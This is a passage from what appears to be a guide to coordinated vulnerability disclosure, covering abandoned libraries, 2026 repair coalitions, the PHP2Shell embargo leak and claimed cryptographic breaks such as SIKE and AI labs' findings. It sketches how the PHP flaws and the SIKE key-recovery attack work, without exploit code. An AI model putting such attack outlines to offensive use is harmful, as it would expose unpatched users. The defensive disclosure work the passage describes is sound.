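|---|---|---|---|
| Build tool | 2,000,000 | Its own user's | Yes |
| Photo album | 500,000 | Strangers' | No reply to the last two |
| Mail previewer | 300,000 | Strangers', automatically | Yes |
| Document viewer | 80,000 | Strangers' | Already knows |

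The mail previewer's developers are a better first contact than the build tool's, even though the build tool has the most downloads. An attacker could reach the previewer's users just by sending them a message, and its developers are likely to act. The photo album's developers come next, and the user should ask them for a security contact before sending any details. The build tool can wait, since an attacker would first have to get a bad font into its user's own files.

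Each new recipient may also leak the flaw, so telling one more project is not always worth the risk. Suppose each recipient has a 0.1% chance of leaking it per week, the illustrative rate from the MadeYouReset case, and fixes already in preparation will protect 1 million people by the publication date, eight weeks away. One more recipient has about a 0.8% chance of leaking the flaw before then, so telling it would expose an average of 8,000 of those people early. If the recipient has an even chance of having a fix ready in time, telling it makes sense only if it has more than 16,000 users. With one week to go, the threshold is about 2,000.

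This treats exposing one person early as equal to leaving one person without a fix, and nobody knows the real leak rate. But it still suggests contacting small dependents late, provided they have time to act. Many of them may only need to change the name or version of one library. Edera told the maintainers and its selected projects on the same day, which was reasonable because it already had patches to offer.

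### When no fix will come

On 21 October Edera published its patches for the two newest forks, but tokio-tar still had no fixed release. Edera told tokio-tar's users to move to Astral's fork, and said it would archive its own so that people would not have to choose between the two. For users who could neither patch nor switch forks, it suggested the standard tar library, which might require them to redesign part of their program, or precautions such as unpacking archives in a sandbox and blocking overwrites of existing files.

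A finder can publish the same kinds of help for any abandoned library. The warning is the minimum, and it does not require programming skill. A notice about libink might read:

```
libink: malformed font crashes every release (no fix expected)

Affected: all versions up to 2.4.0, the last release (March 2021).
Effect: a font inside a document crashes the program that opens it.
Nobody has established whether an attacker could do more.
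Replacement: libink-next 1.3.2, a maintained fork, has the fix.
If you cannot switch: apply the attached patch, or turn off
embedded fonts.
Owners: we wrote to both in August and October. Neither replied.
```

The notice should go to the language's advisory database and a public mailing list, and the user can ask for a CVE identifier that names the abandoned package itself. The reproducer can stay private at first, because the fork's maintainers already have it and an attacker could use it against everyone still on the old version. The patch reveals the flaw, as SiCk showed with Dirty Frag, so it is best to publish it with the warning, once the active forks have released their fixes.

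Recommending a replacement needs care, because an attacker can also publish a fork. In the xz attack, discovered in 2024, someone spent years gaining the trust of a compression library's lone maintainer, while accounts that were probably fake complained that he was too slow. The attacker then added a backdoor to the software. The user should check who publishes a fork, how long they have done so and whether established projects depend on it. Maintainers also have good reason to distrust a stranger who offers to take over their package.

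An unmaintained project sometimes has an obvious successor. In November 2026, *This Week in Package Management* (Nesbitt, 2026) reported three critical flaws in OpenVox, a community fork of Puppet, a system for managing many computers at once. The flaws also affected every known version of Puppet, but the open-source original no longer receives security fixes. The group behind OpenVox fixed OpenVox and advised Puppet's users to migrate.

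Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) reported in late November that attackers were exploiting a flaw in Idunno.AntiCsrf, an abandoned library in older web applications, to run their own code. Someone who finds a flaw in an abandoned library therefore has good reason to warn its users, even without expecting a fix.

### Repair coalitions in 2026

More libraries could soon be left without an active maintainer, like tokio-tar. According to Tom's Hardware's *Modern software is built on the backs of low-paid maintainers*, 11 of 23 critical projects in a recent review had only one or two maintainers. The maintainer of libxml2, which many programs use to read XML, stepped down in September 2025 after years of work for little income. Meanwhile, AI tools keep finding flaws. The Linux Foundation (2026) announced a repair effort, Akrites, on 25 June. At the time, the head of the security company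 Endor Labs said developers had patched fewer than 5% of the thousands of confirmed open-source flaws found in recent months.

About twenty organisations founded Akrites, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and the Rust Foundation. Its response team is supposed to check reports, remove duplicates, prepare fixes and coordinate publication. At first, only the team assigned to a case can see the report, according to The Decoder's *Linux Foundation and 20 tech giants launch Akrites to fix open-source flaws*. Francis Perron, the response team's director, wrote in August that the team would normally have a patch ready before telling a project about a flaw, and would use the project's existing reporting channel. This would save maintainers much of the work that wore out curl's team.

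Akrites promises to act as "maintainer of last resort" when a critical package has no active maintainer. On oss-security, David Wheeler of the Linux Foundation, who does not work on Akrites, stressed that this applies only if there is no active maintainer at all. libexpat's maintainer, Pipping, replied that everything depends on how Akrites defines "active". His concern applies to tokio-tar. Someone there answered Edera within a day, so the project might not qualify under a strict definition, even though its users never got a fix.

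The promise covers fixes only to a package's latest version, so it may not help people who cannot upgrade. The fixed copy may also need a new name. In *The Maintainer of Last Resort*, Chainguard, one of the founding companies, proposes that Akrites step in only after its team has failed to find the maintainer and get a patch accepted in time. It would then keep forks in a shared GitHub organisation and publish them under separate names on the usual registries. A separate name is safer than letting a stranger take over the old one, as the xz attacker in effect did. But users of the old package would have to switch by hand, a choice astral-tokio-tar already offered tokio-tar's users.

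*Linux Foundation's Akrites to Go Live in September* (Poireault, 2026) says that by mid-August Akrites had received thousands of reports, about 30% of them duplicates. It had only a first draft of its tools, which build on CERT/CC's VINCE, and expected to start taking automated reports in September. An interview with its chief technology officer on the technology site TFiR describes it as open to researchers' findings as well as AI-generated ones. Before suggesting Akrites, an assistant should check its website to see whether it is accepting reports and whether an individual can send one.

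Alpha-Omega, a Linux Foundation fund, promised Akrites its first funding. In March, the Linux Foundation had announced $12.5 million in grants from seven AI and technology companies and divisions, which Alpha-Omega and the Open Source Security Foundation would manage. A fund can pay for repairs, but it is not the right place to send a file that triggers a crash.

Other coalitions have delivered more, mostly to large organisations. Infosecurity Magazine describes Lightwell, from IBM and Red Hat, and Athena, led by Chainguard. Banks run a third coalition, OSERA. The Linux Foundation reported OSERA's first release in its October newsletter.

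| Effort | Delivered | Promised, or open to few |
|---|---|---|
| Akrites | A draft of its tools and an intake of reports, by August | Repairs to critical packages that nobody maintains |
| Alpha-Omega | A role in managing $12.5 million in grants | First funding for Akrites |
| OSERA | Secure updates for more than 50 Java libraries | Shared security standards and further fixes |
| Lightwell | A stream of signed packages, free to some universities and charities | Repairs to the exact version a customer runs, at first only for founding partners |
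| Athena | More than 40,000 vulnerabilities "processed" by early July | Disclosure to the original projects, after members have received protected versions |

Athena's figure does not show how many flaws anyone fixed. Akrites has a better measure of success. In *We All Depend on Open Source. We Will Defend It Together*, its founders say they will judge their work by how many systems install a fix, not by how many fixes they publish. Athena's members get repaired software before the public learns of a flaw. This protects the banks among them, but people outside the coalition remain exposed for longer if the secret gets out. Jonathan Corbet, who maintains the Linux kernel's documentation, doubts that secrecy still makes sense when AI models can find the same flaws, and fears that it will only delay fixes.

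The user can report a flaw in an abandoned library to Akrites, if Akrites is open, but should still write to the maintainers of the active forks on the same day. Astral's developers answered Edera within a day and already had a package that people could switch to.

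## How long to keep a flaw secret: PHP2Shell

Unlike tokio-tar, the programming language PHP has paid developers and a security team, and in 2026 several large companies were helping them. They still needed 71 days to release a fix for the pair of flaws known as PHP2Shell. About 70% of websites run on PHP, including every site built with WordPress. The developers tried to keep the flaws secret until all of those sites could update, but the news leaked 23 hours before the release.

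### What goes wrong inside PHP

When someone opens a web page, PHP builds the data for that request in memory, up to a limit the site's administrator sets. If the request reaches the limit, PHP stops and jumps to its clean-up code. Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026) explains that this can happen when PHP has built only part of a piece of data. The clean-up code treats the data as complete and acts on whatever bytes are there. An attacker who chooses the contents of the request carefully can use those bytes to run their own code on the server. This flaw is CVE-2026-109618. In the second flaw, CVE-2026-109619, PHP keeps using memory it has already released, so one request can interfere with a later one.

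Neither attack requires a password. According to the advisory in PHP's *News Archive* (2026), the risk is highest where PHP runs inside the Apache web server, because a demonstrated exploit works there before any of the website's own code runs. Careful programming by the site's owner therefore does not stop it. The advisory lists settings that block some of the attacks, but warns that only the update makes a server safe.

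### Two years without a deadline

The PHP Foundation published an account of the case on the day of the release. According to @IT's summary of it, *PHP脆弱性問題は“また起こる” 事件の裏にあったエンジニアの根深い課題* (2026), a contracted developer noticed signs of the first flaw in 2024 while repairing problems that an outside audit had found. Nobody knew how to exploit the flaw, so the team gave clearer problems priority. The team considered several fixes, but each risked breaking existing programs, making denial of service easier, or forcing other people to rewrite their PHP extensions. It wanted a consensus on a fix but never reached one.

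The Korea Times' *What to know about the AI-detected security bug* (2026) reports that the Foundation has called this a structural failure and blames both how the security team made decisions and a lack of resources. The Foundation has one full-time employee, its director Elizabeth Barron, and 14 mostly part-time contractors.

No disclosure deadline pushed the developers to decide, because a deadline starts when a finder reports a flaw, and they had found this one themselves. They could have discussed it in public as an ordinary bug, since nobody could exploit it at the time. That might have brought in help, but it might also have given a patient attacker two years to find a way to exploit it. The Foundation has chosen a less risky remedy. Root.cz's *PHP chce vylepšit bezpečnostní politiku a nasadí více odborníků, auditorů i nástrojů* reports that the security team plans to decide by majority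 and to involve the Foundation's leadership earlier in difficult cases.

### From the first report to the release

Calif, the company that found the HTTP/2 bomb, began auditing PHP in July 2026 at the Foundation's request. It used OpenAI's models under *Patch the Planet* (2026), an OpenAI programme that combines AI-assisted searches of open-source code with review by human experts. Except for the entry about Amazon, the times below are in UTC and come from the Foundation's account, as relayed by @IT and Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026).

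| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 July | Calif starts its audit |
| 11 August | Ryan Austin of Calif reports a way to run code on a server through the problem first seen in 2024. OpenAI reports the same cause |
| 24 August | Wiz, a security company owned by Google, reports another way to attack |
| 18 September | OpenAI reports a further one |
| 17 October | One of Amazon's decoy servers records an attempted attack |
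| 20 October, about 15:00 | The two CVE numbers start to spread online |
| 20 October, 19:30 | PHP announces that a release is coming and moves it from 22 to 21 October |
| 20 October, about 20:00 | Calif publishes a video of its exploit by mistake |
| 21 October, 07:41 | Chainguard publishes software that contains the fix |
| 21 October, 14:00 | PHP releases the fix |

Austin was not sure at first that the AI tool was right, and he checked the result himself before reporting it. According to Fakti.bg's *Напуснал училище на 13 г. хакер спаси интернет от глобална катастрофа*, he told The Times that the hardest part was warning the affected organisations without letting the details reach criminals.

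OpenAI attributes the two months to the difficulty of the repair, which required major changes to PHP's engine, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026). The later reports probably added to the work, since a fix designed only for Austin's attack might have left the others possible. From July, the team also dealt with more than a hundred other reports that were invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce.

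News reports disagree about the planned date. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* gives 21 October and treats the 22nd as the leaker's mistake. But the Foundation, which ran the release, says it was planned for 14:00 on 22 October until the leak. The head of the security company watchTowr also remembered the planned day as a Thursday, which was the 22nd.

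### The consultant who thought there was no embargo

The leak came from a self-employed consultant who posts on the forum Hacker News as petecooper. He had no connection with any of the organisations involved. He warned that PHP would soon announce two flaws that let attackers take over servers, and he listed their CVE numbers. He put the severity of both at 10, the maximum, when PHP had rated them 9.2.

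He later apologised. In a statement quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic*, he said he had wanted to alert people who follow PHP's four-week release cycle. His contact had told him that there was no embargo, and her own contact had told her the same. At least two people had passed on the news before he posted it, and the warning to keep it secret had not reached him.

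The post contained no technical details, but anyone who read it learned that PHP had a flaw worth looking for. Before repeating such news from a friend, a user should ask whether the project itself has published anything, whether the friend heard the news directly from someone working on the fix, and whether it carried a Traffic Light Protocol label. Security teams use these colour labels to mark who may see a message, from red (only the named recipients) to clear (anyone). If the project has published nothing, the user should assume there is an embargo, whatever the friend says.

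An assistant can check the project's website for an announcement. If it finds none and the user has asked for help with a public post, it can suggest a private message to the project instead:

```
Someone outside your project has told me that you will soon
announce two serious flaws, and gave me their CVE numbers.
I have not shared this. Is it public, and if not, when will it be?
You may also want to know that the news is travelling.
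```

The last sentence may be the most useful to the project, which can then prepare to release early. Meanwhile, the user can arrange, without saying why, for someone to be available to update their own servers.

### The last 23 hours

In its announcement, quoted in TechRadar's *Website admins across the world bracing for impact* (2026), PHP reserved the right to release the fix even earlier if details became public or attacks began. Calif's video came out half an hour later. Calif deleted it, but people had already copied it. Within hours of the leak, a researcher also posted what he said were the full details, with two proofs of concept. iTnews said in *Critical flaws strike PHP as disclosure embargo is broken* (2026) that it could not confirm that either worked.

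Chainguard, which supplies ready-built software, had received the fix in advance along with other distributors, but published its version more than six hours before the agreed time. The Foundation objected that attackers could compare Chainguard's files with the old ones and work out the flaw while most people had no update. Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding* calls the early release an accident, but Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, has said it was his decision. He made it after talking to several researchers, and told the group immediately afterwards. He apologised, but told Politico, in an interview relayed by 24 Chasa's *Изкуственият интелект откри критичен пропуск в програмния език PHP*, that he believed attacks had started and that his action had not harmed other defenders. Others involved disputed his evidence of attacks.

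Lorenc was probably right that people were already trying to use the flaws. Amazon later dated the first proof of concept it saw to about 02:00 that morning. But PHP had said that such evidence could bring the release forward. He could have taken his evidence to the PHP team and asked it to release the fix immediately, so that everyone would receive it at the same time.

The team might also have released the fix sooner without him. An earlier release would have reached administrators who build PHP from source, but those who rely on a distribution would have had to wait for its package. PHP had sent distributions the patches in advance, and Chainguard's package was evidently ready, but nobody has shown that the other distributions' packages were.

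Cloudflare made a less visible exception. Its firewall began blocking the attacks about nine hours before the release, including for non-paying customers, according to The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*. Its competitor Fastly argues in *CVEs and Good Corporate Citizenship* that anyone can learn about a flaw by testing which requests such a firewall rule blocks. Fastly does not name the company it is criticising. The objection is sound for a flaw that is still secret, but weaker here because the exploit was already on video and attackers had easier places to look than a firewall.

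### Attacks before and after the fix

The attempt on 17 October is harder to explain, because it came three days before the leak. Amazon runs decoy servers to see what attackers try, and one of them received a PHP2Shell attack through a commercial service that hides its users' addresses. In the statement quoted in TechRadar's *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix* (2026), Amazon concludes that the sender was probably malicious and says it does not know how they learned of the flaw. The sender may have heard about it from someone covered by the embargo, which would mean PHP had informed too many people, or found it independently, which would mean it had stayed secret too long. Barron has said that nobody reported any exploitation before the fix, which is consistent with Amazon's account because the attack reached a decoy rather than a real victim.

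*AI Found Catastrophic Vulnerabilities in PHP* (Richter, 2026) reproduces figures from Cloudflare's chief executive, which show that the company saw thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the release, tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it, and millions by that night. The earliest attempts came after Calif's video, so these figures do not show that attackers had known about the flaw for long.

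Few attempts succeeded. An attacker has to know the exact version and build of PHP on the server and get past a protection that places code at random positions in memory. Yotam Perkal of Pluto Security told TechRadar that most public exploits did not work reliably on real systems. Three weeks after the release, ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* reported only a handful of confirmed break-ins, and some experts thought the danger had been overblown.

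The known victims were mostly security devices that contain PHP. Check Point traced attacks on its own gateways to 30 October, nine days after the fix. Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP Releases Patches to Fix 18 Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that the attackers installed backdoors and, in some cases, tools for destroying virtual servers. Other attackers broke into Palo Alto Networks firewalls whose administration pages were open to the internet. Cybernews' *PHP won’t let admins catch a break* (2026) adds that suspected China-linked hackers breached a network affiliated with the US government. It also cites internet scans by Censys, which found that more than half of the exposed servers still had no update in mid-November. This evidence suggests that slow updating did more damage than the leak.

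The leak also did harm, because for almost a day administrators knew of the danger but could do nothing about it except switch their sites off. Britain took 32 government services offline, and Australia's cybersecurity agency took down the website where it published its advice.

### What other deadlines would have meant

The table applies six organisations' rules to the report of 11 August, as if each had received or sent it that day. The limits for CERT/CC, linux-distros and the Linux kernel are those described earlier. Google's Project Zero and Anthropic normally allow 90 days for the flaws they find. The last row comes from OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025).

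| Organisation | Normal limit | What can change it | Result for PHP2Shell |
|---|---|---|---|
| linux-distros | 14 days from the first message | The list prefers less than 7 | 25 August |
| Linux kernel | 7 days once a fix exists | Up to 14 in exceptional cases | No date until there is a fix |
| CERT/CC | 45 days, with or without a fix | Sooner if attackers are using the flaw, later for some very hard repairs or by negotiation | 25 September |
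| Project Zero | 90 days, plus 30 before it gives details if the fix arrives in time | 7 days if attackers are using the flaw | 9 November |
| Anthropic | 90 days | Sooner if attackers are using the flaw | 9 November |
| OpenAI | None | It may publish if the vendor agrees, does not respond or is not acting diligently, if attackers are using the flaw, or if the law requires it | No date |

PHP's developers had known about Wiz's attack for only one day on 25 August and had no fix ready, and by 25 September they had known about OpenAI's latest attack for a week. CERT/CC would probably have agreed to extend its deadline, because it already makes an exception for repairs to the core of an operating system, and a language engine is similar. A 90-day limit would have left 19 days to spare.

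OpenAI's policy gives maintainers the most freedom, which suited a repair of this size. It would help less with a project that kept postponing a decision, as PHP did from 2024. OpenAI could publish if it decided the maintainers were not acting diligently, but they would not know in advance when that would happen. A fixed date that both sides can extend avoids this problem.

Some flaws don't need to be kept secret until they are fixed. Two days after the release, PHP disclosed another flaw, CVE-2026-115560, that it would not fix until 19 November. Attackers could exploit it only on sites with a rare combination of settings, and the early announcement let administrators protect those sites fully and immediately by turning off one feature. PHP2Shell had only partial workarounds.

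### Whether AI has made long embargoes pointless

Secrecy protects users only until attackers find the flaw for themselves. Three teams reported ways to attack PHP within two weeks in August, but two of them were closely connected, since Calif was using OpenAI's models in OpenAI's own programme when OpenAI reported the same cause. Wiz's discovery is therefore better evidence than the timing of the reports that secrets of this kind no longer last. Lee, in *PHP vulnerabilities*, reports Wiz's estimate that one researcher, working with AI, did in a week what would have taken a world-class team months. A government's hackers could also have used AI to find the flaw that quickly.

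The duplicate Linux kernel reports that Willy Tarreau described support the same conclusion. The kernel's treat-as-public rule, Jeremy Stanley's remarks on oss-security and Valsorda's doubts about the value of a finder's silence are all based on the same idea.

Attackers also react faster once a fix is public. Probes for a flaw in cohttp, an OCaml library for web traffic, began within minutes of its public fix. UA.News' *OpenAI model helped identify a vulnerability in PHP* reports that, according to former White House cybersecurity coordinator Michael Daniel, the time between a technical demonstration and its appearance in attack tools has fallen from one or two months to hours or days. This is a good reason not to keep a flaw secret after publishing its fix, as happened with Dirty Frag, and to have updates ready for as many people as possible before the fix appears. Preparing those updates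 takes time.

The case for a long embargo is strongest while there is no fix. If Calif had published in August, site owners would have had only partial workarounds for up to ten weeks. Many would have had to leave a site exposed or switch it off, and Britain's 32 services could not have stayed offline until October. The first recorded attempt to use PHP2Shell came 67 days after Austin's report, so secrecy apparently protected users for most of that time. Lee considers the episode a victory for the defenders, though that judgement could change if an attack went undetected. A flaw that a chatbot finds in an afternoon would also be much harder to keep secret.

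Slow updates are a weaker argument for a long delay, because no embargo can last until everyone has updated. About 73% of PHP installations were running versions the project no longer supports. PHP used part of the delay to help these users, and released basic source-code fixes for versions 7.4, 8.0 and 8.1. But waiting another month probably won't make an administrator who has ignored updates for four years install one any sooner.

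Once a fix exists, a rough calculation can help a project decide whether to publish today or wait one more week so that more distributions can prepare packages. Let s be the share of servers that would get an update on the day of release only if the project waits, and let a be the chance that attackers obtain the flaw during that week. Publishing today exposes the share s for a week, while waiting exposes every server with probability a. If each exposed server counts equally, waiting is better when s is greater than a. With s at 20% and a at 5%, publishing today would expose four times as many servers on average.

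The comparison ignores that a published flaw attracts far more attackers than a secret one, which favours waiting, and that people who know of a flaw can switch off their servers, which favours publishing. The comparison still explains why the date had to move on 20 October. Once the CVE numbers were public, many more people had a reason to look for the flaws. This raised a sharply, and only a large gain in s could have justified keeping to the old plan. PHP had 47 hours left when the numbers leaked, and shortened the wait to 23.

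### OpenAI's proposed process

On the day of the release, OpenAI proposed a standard process for critical flaws in widely used software. Help Net Security's *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (2026) describes five stages:

1. The maintainers, finders and technical partners confirm the flaw and build a fix, and use AI models to look for ways around it.
2. A few affected organisations get early access, for example to adapt the fix to an older version or to write firewall rules.
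3. The group informs governments.
4. Once the fix and the date are settled, the maintainers tell more distributors, hosting companies and other operators.
5. After the release, the group publishes advice and helps people install the update.

Organisations would get early access based on how many others they protect, how much time they need, and whether they can keep a secret. Each would receive only the details its work requires, and the maintainers would have the final say. The group would reconsider the date if attackers used the flaw, if it leaked, if a public patch revealed it, or if a stalled repair was putting users at risk. The last condition would have applied to PHP in 2025 if anyone had known then how serious the problem was.

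Telling most recipients late is the best part of the plan. In the rough model from the MadeYouReset case, each recipient has a 0.1% chance of leaking the flaw in any week. If 110 organisations know for ten weeks, the chance that the flaw stays secret is 33%. If 10 know for ten weeks and the other 100 know only for the last week, the chance rises to 82%. The real leak rate is unknown, but late notice reduces the risk whatever the rate.

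The plan does less about people who hear the news second-hand. The consultant would not have been on anyone's list of recipients, and none of the five stages would have made him aware of the embargo. Akamai writes in *TLP Is Not a Suggestion* that the Traffic Light Protocol isn't legally binding and works because participants choose to follow it. But the label has to stay with the message when it is passed on, so senders should put the embargo and its end date in the first line of each message, next to the CVE numbers.

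OpenAI also leaves open how long the secrecy should last and has asked maintainers, researchers and operators for their views. It expects discoveries of this kind to increase sharply in the coming months, so several embargoes as demanding as PHP's could soon run at once. On 19 November, the PHP team fixed 18 more vulnerabilities, seven of them critical, in a regular release that it had announced beforehand without technical details.

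OpenAI has also asked whether governments or operators should be allowed to use a flaw to repair systems they own or are authorised to manage but can no longer log in to. This would help with forgotten servers, but it would need strict proof of ownership, because using the same technique on someone else's server is a break-in.

The user with the crashing document viewer needs none of this machinery, but can still suggest a date. Ninety days is a reasonable offer to a single vendor, and the report could end like this:

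```
I will keep this private until you release a fix or until
5 March 2027, whichever comes first. If you need longer, please
tell me why and suggest another date. If you learn that someone is
already using this flaw, I would like to agree an earlier one.
```

The user should send this only if they are prepared to publish in March. Someone who only wants the viewer to stop crashing can leave the date out and ask the vendor when it expects a fix.

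## A claimed break of a cryptographic algorithm

PHP's developers could repair PHP2Shell because the mistake was in their own code. An encryption algorithm is a published mathematical method that thousands of unrelated programs use, so no vendor can repair it for everyone. Suppose the document viewer can encrypt a file so that only someone with the key can read it, and the user finds a way to read encrypted files without the key. They first need to know whether the flaw is in the viewer or the algorithm.

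If the viewer generates predictable keys, its vendor can fix that, and the report goes to the vendor's usual security contact. In October 2026 the makers of most major browsers blocked eight website certificates from the Indian company eMudhra because of weak keys of this sort, according to Mediasat's *Cryptographers form a group to help respond if internet encryption is broken* (2026). The user can lock a file with a different program that uses the same algorithm and try the trick again. If it fails, the viewer's code is the likely cause. If it works on every program that follows the specification correctly, the algorithm itself may be broken. In that case everyone has to move to another algorithm, which takes years, and attackers can still read any old encrypted messages they have stored.

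### SIKE: a break that anyone could run

SIKE was a method for two computers to agree on a secret key, designed to withstand attacks by future quantum computers. On 5 July 2022, NIST, which sets US encryption standards, moved it into the fourth round of its competition for such "post-quantum" methods, and researchers broke it before the end of the month.

In SIKE, each side's secret is a map from one mathematical curve to another. Each side also publishes where its map sends certain points, because the other side needs this to finish the calculation. Castryck and Decru, in *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH*, used those points and a theorem from 1997 to check a guess at a small part of the secret. At SIKE's highest security level, the secret has 239 digits in base 3, which allows about 10^114 possibilities. The attack guesses the first six digits together, in up to 729 tries, then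 finds the rest one at a time with at most three tries each, for a total of fewer than 1,500 guesses. On a single processor core, the attack took 20 hours and 37 minutes at this level and about an hour at the lowest level.

Castryck and Decru put the paper and their code in a public archive, so everyone received them at once. They thanked Craig Costello, one of SIKE's designers, for questions and suggestions, so he may have known of the work beforehand. On 30 July, Doge Protocol (2022), a member of NIST's public forum, posted a link to the paper there in *Key recovery attack on SIDH*. Fourteen minutes later David Jao, who co-invented the underlying method in 2011, replied that the result was legitimate. He had been waiting to let Castryck and Decru announce it themselves.

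Other people could check the claim themselves. Microsoft had offered $50,000 for solving a smaller version of SIKE, and the code solved it in about six minutes. Sutherland's *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH* (2022) set out to repeat this in front of an audience on 1 August. The security company NCC Group rewrote the attack in different mathematical software within about a week, as described in *Implementing the Castryck-Decru SIDH Key Recovery Attack in SageMath*. Jao mentioned a possible change to SIKE that might have stopped the attack, but by 10 August another paper claimed to break the changed version too.

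Immediate publication did little harm because SIKE was still a candidate and few people depended on it. Secrecy might not have lasted anyway. Just before posting their paper, Castryck and Decru learned that Luciano Maino and Chloe Martindale were working on related ideas.

### Chen's lattice paper: a proof with one wrong step

Most of the leading post-quantum methods rely on lattices, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Their security depends on problems such as finding the shortest distance between two grid points. *Quantum Algorithms for Lattice Problems* (Chen, 10 April 2024) described a quantum algorithm that would approximate this distance in polynomial time, meaning the work grows only as a fixed power of the number of dimensions, n. The answer could be too large by a factor of roughly n^4.5. Until then, fast methods could guarantee only an exponentially worse answer.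 The computer scientist Aaronson (2024), in *That IACR preprint*, called the result an extremely big deal if correct, though it would not quite have broken the main lattice-based systems.

Yilei Chen also told everyone at once, by posting his paper in the archive that Castryck and Decru had used. But nobody had a quantum computer that could run his algorithm, so people had to check it by reading the proof line by line. On 16 April, *A Note on Quantum Algorithms for Lattice Problems* (Shmueli, 2024) alleged an error, but Shmueli withdrew the note three days later. On 18 April, Hongxun Wu and Thomas Vidick independently found a bug in step 9. The same day, Chen added a notice to his paper in which he thanked them both, said he did not know how to fix the bug, and withdrew his main claim. *New Lattice Cryptanalytic Technique* (Schneier, 2024) reproduces the notice.

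The paper had been public for eight days when its main result was found to be wrong. Chen was a specialist, and other specialists took the paper seriously enough to find the mistake. It might take much longer for anyone to read a stranger's proof carefully, which is a good reason to offer something easier to check whenever the claim allows it.

### December 2026: findings that outsiders cannot check

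Anthropic and OpenAI published a joint statement on 5 December 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). While testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms, and they withheld the methods and the exact dates of discovery. They said the findings were no immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards.

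The labs had first told the US government, through the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which belongs to NIST. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that private talks had been going on since the summer, and that Google took part to a lesser extent. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026). The public heard on 2 December, when the NSA urged a faster move to post-quantum methods. The joint statement does not mention telling the algorithms' designers.

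The British centre's technology chief, Ollie Whitehouse, called the discovery new and valid, but the public cannot repeat whatever check he relied on. Two companies found weaknesses separately, which is some support, although they have not said whether they found the same ones. Both are also bringing forward the switch of their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027, which would be an expensive response to a mistake. According to VandeHei, the labs have not cracked encryption but think they plausibly could with enough computing power. The weaknesses therefore probably reduce the computing power an attack needs, but not yet by enough to make it practical.

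Withholding the methods makes sense here because these algorithms, unlike SIKE, are in use. A published method would help attackers until the switch to other algorithms is complete. But withholding the methods also prevents outside cryptographers from finding mistakes in them, and Chen's paper shows how valuable that review can be.

Anthropic had just handled a separate result more openly. Its models had found a quantum attack on the kind of lattices that NIST's new standards use. On 16 November, the company showed the work to several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new group of 21 cryptographers, according to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). Anthropic also presented it at a closed meeting at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. On 30 November, the company published four papers, with the main claims written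 out for the proof checker Lean, as Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy* reports. CIRG published its assessment the same day and found that even 2^1000 quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of the standards.

Experts were able to produce a useful opinion in two weeks, but the news did not stay quiet that long. Rumours over the preceding weekend led some people to fear for banking and messaging. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) quotes the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi, who had received an early copy and asked why it was left to people like him to reassure cryptocurrency owners. Anthropic could have said in one sentence which systems were safe without revealing anything about the method.

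### Should the research slow down?

The NSA asked Anthropic and OpenAI to suspend their work on cryptography, according to a New York Times report summarised by Faisal (2026) in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*. The agency wanted any later work confined to a small team in close contact with it. Neither side had publicly confirmed the request when Faisal wrote. VandeHei also reports a request to pause and says it is unclear whether all the labs agreed. Some intelligence officials feared that China could steal the work and use it to break encryption.

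Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, accepts that finders should disclose a dangerous break carefully and allow time for a response, but she objects to slowing the research itself (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). She argues that cryptography is strong because people have openly attacked it for decades, and that nobody can assume a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser has an interest in the matter, since she co-founded a company that sells encryption products. The NSA has one too, since it breaks codes as well as protecting them, and a small team working with it would give it an early view of new attacks.

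The strongest argument for a pause is that nobody can steal a method that does not exist yet. If rivals are a year behind, a pause could give banks and governments most of a year to switch algorithms. But the two companies reached their findings separately, which suggests that others could too, and a pause in two American labs would not stop them. It would also delay finding out which algorithms still look safe. CIRG has asked the labs to report what they tried and which systems withstood the attacks. One of its members, Chris Peikert, has called on them to publish failed attacks, according to Coin Insider's *Top Cryptographers Form Review Group as AI Fuels Security Debate*.

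Goldwasser has the stronger argument about research, at least while the labs can keep dangerous methods from being stolen. The NSA's worry is a good reason for tightening security and giving fewer people access, and the companies say they have done both.

### A test that keeps the method secret

A user who thinks they have broken an algorithm can often prove it without explaining how. Much of today's encryption uses RSA, which relies on the difficulty of factoring, or splitting a large number into the two primes that someone multiplied to make it. If the user claims to be able to factor 3233 and answers "53 and 61", anyone can check by multiplication:

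```
53 × 61 = 53 × 60 + 53 = 3180 + 53 = 3233
```

The check shows that the answer is right and reveals nothing about the method. But it proves very little, because almost any method works on a number this small. Trying the primes in order, starting with 2, reaches 53 on the sixteenth attempt. A number from a real 2,048-bit key has 617 digits, and factoring it the same way would mean trying around 10^305 primes.

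A cleverer method can mislead its inventor even more. The square root of 3233 is just under 57, and 57² is 3249, which is 16 more than 3233. Since 16 is 4², the factors are 57 − 4 and 57 + 4, or 53 and 61. This takes one step only because the factors are close together. With two random primes of 1,024 bits each, the search would never finish in practice.

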